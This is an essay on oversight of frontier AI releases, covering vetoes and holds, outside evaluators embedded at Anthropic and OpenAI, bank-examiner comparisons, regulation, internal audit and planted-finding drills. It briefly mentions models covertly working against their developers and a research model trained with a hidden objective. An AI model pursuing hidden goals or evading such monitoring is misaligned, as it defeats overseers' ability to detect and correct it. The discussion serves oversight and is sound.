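Overruling an objection is easier to justify when the possible harm is limited. NASA's objectors could accept the launch because they thought damage would probably mean losing the shuttle but not its crew. A chief executive who overrules an objection to a model can make a similar argument only if the company can still contain the harm after release. It might be able to do that in a small trial with 50 known users, but not after a launch to the general public.

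### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Even a body with the right to approve releases can fail to block one if someone can launch without its approval. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

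Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that after the board learned of the tests, it did nothing to stop a wider release. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors heard of the episode from an employee, not from Altman.

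The test was small, and there is no evidence that it caused serious harm. It happened before the Preparedness team existed, so it doesn't reflect on that team. But it shows that the right to approve releases can depend on technical access, because Microsoft had a copy of the model and could connect it to a product without the board's help. A company can close this gap by requiring a second person's digital credential before its systems release a new model, and by writing the same requirement into contracts with partners.

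### Objections to a veto

The most common objection to a veto is that it would make companies too cautious. People will blame an evaluator who approves a dangerous model, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when an evaluator blocks a safe one. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company and its customers $200 million, and an accident would cause $100 billion in damage. If the company counts both losses equally, the delay is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.2 percent chance of preventing the accident. An evaluator worried only about blame might insist on the delay at 0.01 percent, while a product manager worried only about the launch might refuse it at 5 percent.

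This is a good argument against giving one evaluator the final decision, but it applies equally to someone judged mainly on launches. It also depends on somebody being able to estimate the chance, which is often what people disagree about. A hold suits that situation because it gives people time to reduce the uncertainty before someone who can see both sides makes the final decision.

A related worry is that a veto helps less careful rivals. OpenAI already has a rule that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but the company's leaders would judge whether OpenAI had met them. The person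 who can veto a release should also be able to veto a claim that competition justifies a weaker safeguard.

Critics also argue that a veto blurs responsibility. Developers may take less care if they expect evaluators to catch every problem, and a chief executive can defend a bad launch by pointing out that nobody blocked it. The drug industry addresses the same problem by keeping the manufacturer liable whatever the quality unit signs. An AI company can similarly have its chief executive sign a statement accepting the residual risk of every major release, whether or not anyone objected.

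The most serious objection to letting the head of safety block a launch is that it gives the chief executive a stronger reason to choose someone who won't. Such an appointment would be easy at OpenAI, where the company's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. A compliant person with a veto may be worse than an outspoken adviser without one, because the board will assume that someone would stop an unsafe release.

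This pressure would ease if the board committee had to approve the appointment and dismissal of the head of safety and the group's chair. Terms of three or four years would also let them object to one launch without worrying about reappointment before the next. None of this helps if the committee's members are compliant, so the attorneys general have reason to watch who joins it.

### A hold that the chief executive can lift

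The objections apply more to giving evaluators a veto than to letting them place a hold, which would stop a launch but leave the final decision to someone else. A company could let the head of safety and each subject lead place holds, and leave the veto with the board committee.

A hold should last up to ten working days, enough for one substantial test, and a second hold on the same model should require new evidence. Holds should apply to launches, wider access and the restart of a paused training run. Only the chief executive should be able to lift a hold early, because a delegate might also be responsible for the product. The chief executive should give written reasons and send them at once to the board committee, which should have two working days to veto the release before the hold is lifted.

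Suppose the biology lead places a hold on the Monday before a planned Friday launch. The chief executive disagrees and lifts it on Wednesday morning. If the committee doesn't object by Friday morning, the model launches on schedule. If the chief executive instead leaves the hold in place, the launch slips by about a week while evaluators finish the test.

This arrangement would work with either a standalone team or embedded evaluators. OpenAI could introduce it by changing the sentence about the filibuster and naming the people who may place a hold, without deciding whether its Preparedness team still exists.

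## Checking the new arrangement with outside assessors, laws and drills

A board can approve holds, deadlines and direct reporting routes and still not know whether anyone uses them. The managers who designed the new arrangement will want to report that it works, so the board needs evidence from someone else.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore shows the material to outsiders and lets them publish their conclusions.

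According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They don't see customer data or legally privileged material. They usually don't see model architecture either, because METR also works with Anthropic's rivals and could leak it by accident, but Anthropic can approve sharing it when it matters to a risk. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment. The rest of METR's staff are walled off from the team's work.

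Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve anything they publish. METR is in the highest tier, where Anthropic can't stop publication but can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property copied word for word. Anthropic has the final say on what belongs in a category. METR may publicly state how much access it had and whether it thought a removal was justified.

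The first reports differed widely in how much Anthropic redacted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review, yet the company redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing.

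The right to redact anything non-public is broader than the agreed categories announced in October, and it is unclear whether that right applied only to that assessment. Readers of the November report have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's judgement of its own evidence.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, and two of the assessors have published their own accounts.

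| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers who study models' internal workings, embedded at OpenAI | Some findings as work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
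| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with a few models, including at least one for internal use only | One report, on released models only |

OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could copy, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a manager overruled an evaluator, because publishing that finding would not help an attacker.

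Apollo negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal.

A stricter rule covers conversations. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it, such as an evaluator's claim that a manager withheld a result, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

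Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the agreement provides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the biggest gap. Transluce could not publish a warning about a model like the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face incident. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee.

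Researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks the four were good choices and the investigations valuable. Both the criticism of the access and the praise for the choices seem fair. The agreements are a respectable pilot but don't fulfil Altman's promise.

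### How far outsiders can replace an internal team

Assessors who work inside a company can examine how a model is developed and controlled, which assessors given three days with the finished model can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. The danger also depended on controls around the models, such as which runs the company monitored, and an outsider has to see those controls in operation to judge them.

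Outsiders are also freer to speak. They can publish a finding that an employee could only escalate, and OpenAI doesn't decide their promotions.

OpenAI's four assessments cover alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of models. None tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a hardened computer, so none replaces the work of the biology and cybersecurity leads. OpenAI has described independent tests as a supplement to its own evaluations.

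Anthropic's outside help with biology also depends on the company's own testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. 春夏冬 writes that SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. The review was serious, but SecureBio would have had very little to review without an internal team to run the tests and write the report.

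Outside assessors are also limited by time. An internal team can rerun a test whenever the model changes, but an assessor whose six-week pilot has ended has to wait for another contract.

Outside assessors also lack settled methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk. An assessor asked whether a model might resist its developers has to rely on judgement, with no equivalent of the bank statement a financial auditor can check an account against, so another competent assessor might disagree.

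This justifies publishing more evidence, but it is a weak reason to wait, because assessors can already check many simpler claims, such as whether a monitor covered every run or whether a result reached the board by its deadline. Those are some of the most useful things to check at a company that has just split its evaluation team.

Gyges (2026) makes a harsher case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Goodfire's position is also awkward because, according to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

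Ties like these don't make a finding wrong, and people who understand frontier models tend to know each other. But Gyges is right about authority. The published terms give assessors the right to look, ask, publish and complain, but not to stop a release or a training run. Nobody should assume an assessor has that power unless a contract grants it.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful partly because those examiners have a mixed record.

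After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, staff who feared contradicting their superiors, and a search for consensus that weakened findings. One person told Beim: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

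Capture here means that examiners come to see things as the bank does. The report relied on interviews, so it can't show how often capture changed a decision. But the interviewees worked for a public body with legal powers, and the banks didn't set their pay. METR's six employees have fewer protections against the same pressure.

The New York Fed also had trouble acting on what its examiners noticed. Its staff identified risks in the JPMorgan unit that later lost $6 billion and planned to examine the unit, but never did, according to a 2014 report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The inspector general blamed competing priorities, among other things, and found that a 2011 reorganisation of the supervisory team had caused a significant loss of knowledge about the unit. The inspector general could not say whether an examination would have prevented the unit's financial loss.

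Even well-documented warnings may have little effect. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

The statistical evidence is more favourable. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention from supervisors. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared these banks with banks of similar size in districts that had larger ones. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and did not grow more slowly.

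Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied what happens when supervision suddenly weakens. In 1983 a regional regulator of savings and loan associations moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff chose not to go. With fewer supervisors, examinations became less frequent, though nobody had intended to relax supervision. The associations in that region then took more risk than those elsewhere, and their failures cost more.

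Bank examiners seem to make banks safer on average, even though they are sometimes too deferential. This supports Anthropic's decision to bring METR in, but it doesn't show that METR will have a similar effect, because METR and bank examiners have different powers.

| | Resident bank examiners in the US | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | A contract that Anthropic chose to sign |
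| Access | Practically all records | Broad, with agreed exclusions |
| Power to require changes | Yes, through their agency | None in the published terms |
| Publication | Findings usually confidential | Public, after possible redactions |

METR has one advantage over the examiners, because other researchers could criticize a bland METR report, whereas a captured examiner can keep quiet without the public ever knowing. Anthropic also wants several evaluators with this level of access, which would help because one could notice what another had stopped questioning. Each evaluator could rotate its embedded staff and have a colleague who has never worked at the company review their conclusions, as far as the confidentiality rules allow.

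### What the law requires of a company's structure

No current rule requires a frontier AI company to have a standalone evaluation team. The European Union's code of practice comes closest.

The code asks companies to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can presume that it has met this requirement if it assigns the parts as follows. A board committee, or a similar independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks. Executives such as the head of research own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also be responsible for research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the company is managing the risks adequately.

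Under the rule about the monitoring executive, OpenAI can't rely on the presumption if it has given this role to Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety. It would have to show in some other way that its allocation is suitable. OpenAI may have named someone else. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if it had named Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't name the executive who monitors the risk owners, so the public can't check whether the company meets this condition. The document summarizes what OpenAI gives the European authorities, who could ask for the executive's name and reporting line.

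California's SB 53 leaves more to the company. A large developer has to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices, how it reviews tests before deciding to deploy a model, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set the number of evaluators or whom they report to, so a company could embed all of them in other teams without violating it. But a company that promised a separate team in its framework would have to keep the team or publicly change the framework.

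OpenAI made few such promises. It wrote that it "may" seek the opinion of outside experts, which does not require it to. It did promise to assess the framework at least once every 12 months from the date each law took effect. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the first assessment under it is due around the end of 2026. That assessment should cover the months before and after the reported break-up, and a regulator could ask whether the change appears in it.

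The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is the only one of the three that explicitly calls for a team. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should audit.

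Nothing announced so far requires these teams to be separate from the developers. OpenAI could argue that three subject leads under a head of safety count as an internal safety team, and that its four outside assessors meet the other commitment. Mowshowitz thinks the claim about the assessors is plausible. The January standards could still require more, for instance by specifying who sets the team's pay.

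### An auditor who reports to the board

A company can appoint internal auditors before any law requires it. Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued for doing so in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board rather than to senior management. They check whether the company's system for managing risk does what the directors think it does, without repeating the work of the people they audit.

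Schuett draws on the "three lines" model, which banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk:

- People who create a risk in their daily work, such as the developers training a model, also manage it.
- Specialists who don't run that work help the developers and challenge them. A standalone evaluation team belongs here.
- Internal auditors check both groups and report what they find to the board.

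Embedded evaluators work more closely with the developers they are supposed to challenge, so an auditor matters more after the evaluation team is split up. An auditor is also easier to add than a new evaluation team, because the job needs only a few people.

At the imaginary company, an auditor might choose five models at random each year and trace each decision back to the original transcripts. The auditor could check whether evaluators wrote the test plan before seeing the scores, and whether the 63 percent biology result reached the board committee in the evaluator's own words. These checks don't require a biologist, but judging whether the test was any good does, so the auditor should be able to hire one from outside without management's approval.

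The main weakness of audits is that a company could do well on paperwork alone, with perfect records of tests that were far too easy. Schuett accepts that internal audit may not be enough but presents it as an obvious first step. There is little direct evidence that it would make an AI company safer, because hardly anyone has tried it and published the results.

### Repeating tests with a second group

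Someone also has to check the tests, and the best way is to have a second group repeat some of them. That group could come from another subject group, another company or an outside assessor. It should get the model and the question but not the first group's answer.

METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report shows the value of a second opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. According to 春夏冬, Jurkovic and colleagues also agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. That difference matters because the models' abilities will grow.

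Two groups can also estimate how many problems both have missed. Suppose the embedded evaluators find 12 serious problems in a model and a second group, working separately, finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second group's 10 are a rough sample of all the problems, and the embedded evaluators found 6 of those 10, or 60 percent. If their 12 are also 60 percent of all the problems, the total is about 12 / 0.6 = 20. The two groups found 16 between them, so both missed about 4.

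The estimate assumes that each group is equally likely to find a problem whether or not the other group found it. In practice, both groups will find the obvious problems, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed problems too low. The board should therefore treat 4 missed problems as a minimum. The true number could be much higher if both groups use the same tools.

### Drills with planted findings

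Audits and repeat tests examine what people did with real results. A company may have only a few alarming results a year, so it can learn faster by planting fake ones.

In 2015, undercover inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security tested airport screeners and got mock weapons or explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. The screeners' ordinary records would not have shown these failures, because screeners record only the weapons they notice.

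An AI company can test its evaluators by planting a dangerous model and seeing whether they detect the danger. Anthropic researchers did something like this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had much less access to the model and none to its training data, did not. The result supports giving evaluators good access to both.

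A company can also plant a test result to see whether it reaches the people who should act on it. After a reorganisation, this is the more urgent test because the reporting route has changed. The auditor writes a realistic report showing that a model has crossed a threshold and gives it to an evaluator who has agreed to take part. The evaluator sends it to management as usual. The auditor then records when it arrives, whether it still includes the score and whether anyone asked for changes along the way.

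Some planted findings should be hard to handle, because any route will look good if every drill uses a dramatic result at a quiet time. One finding might arrive while the biology lead is on holiday, another might involve both biology and cybersecurity, and a third might arrive the week before a launch and be only slightly above the threshold.

Drills can cause harm themselves, so the auditor must keep a sealed record of every planted finding and reveal the drill before anyone cancels a launch or informs a regulator. Planted results must never get into a published safety report. Staff must treat every finding as real until the auditor tells them otherwise, or they will start to dismiss real alarms as drills. Managers who suspect a drill may behave unusually well, which is also a familiar problem in testing AI models.

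### Reading the results

Boards can't learn much about the new arrangement from what happens at launches, because there are too few of them. Suppose the imaginary company releases 12 models in its first year and nobody blocks any of them. If the arrangement would block a share p of launches in the long run, the chance of seeing no blocks in 12 launches is (1 − p)¹², which falls to 5 percent when p is about 22 percent. The board can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a blocking rate above about 22 percent.

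An arrangement that never blocks a launch could easily produce this record, as could one that blocks one launch in ten. To rule out a block rate above 5 percent, the company would need 59 launches without a block, which would take almost five years at one launch a month. Even then the board would not know whether the rate was right, because all 59 models might have been safe to launch.

Planted findings are more informative because the auditor knows what should have happened to each one. Suppose 14 of 20 reach the board committee on time with their scores unchanged. The best estimate is that the route works 70 percent of the time, but with such a small sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent. That interval is wide enough to include both a route that fails more often than it works and one that is fairly good.

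Comparing the new arrangement with the old one is harder still. If 17 of 20 planted findings had got through before the split, the estimate for the old route would be 85 percent, with a range of about 62 to 97 percent. The two ranges overlap so much that chance could explain the difference. Reliably detecting a fall from 85 to 70 percent would take about 120 planted findings under each arrangement, far more than a company is likely to run.

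Where the six failures happened is more useful to the board than the percentage. If five happened with the same deputy, the board knows what to fix without more statistics. If all six happened in different places, the route probably has too many steps. A company should also run at least a few drills before it splits the team, because it can't test the old route afterwards.

### Warning signs between drills

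Some signs of trouble are visible in ordinary records. Each has possible innocent explanations, so the auditor should look into them before drawing conclusions.

| Warning sign | What the auditor can count | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented overrides | Launches that went ahead despite a written objection, with no signed reason on file | The evaluator withdrew the objection in conversation |
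| Late results | Reports that reached the advisory group after the decision they should have informed | A test failed and evaluators had to repeat it |
| Vacant posts | Days on which a duty had neither a holder nor a deputy | The company is looking for a rare specialist |
| Staff turnover | Evaluators who left or moved to development in the past year | Better offers elsewhere |

An undocumented override is the most serious of these, and one is enough to justify an investigation. A single late report is easy to excuse, so the auditor should track how often reports arrive after the launch decision. If that share rises from one in ten to one in three, evaluators are losing influence over launches, even if their formal role hasn't changed.

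A vacancy matters most when a rule gives a right to whoever holds the post, as OpenAI's governance document did for its head of preparedness.

A rough calculation can help show whether turnover is unusually high. If 15 percent of evaluators normally leave each year, a group of ten will lose four or more by chance about one year in 20. Four departures in a year therefore deserve an explanation, though friends often leave together for reasons unrelated to safety. The auditor should conduct the exit interviews instead of the evaluators' managers, and ask each person which findings they think never reached the board.
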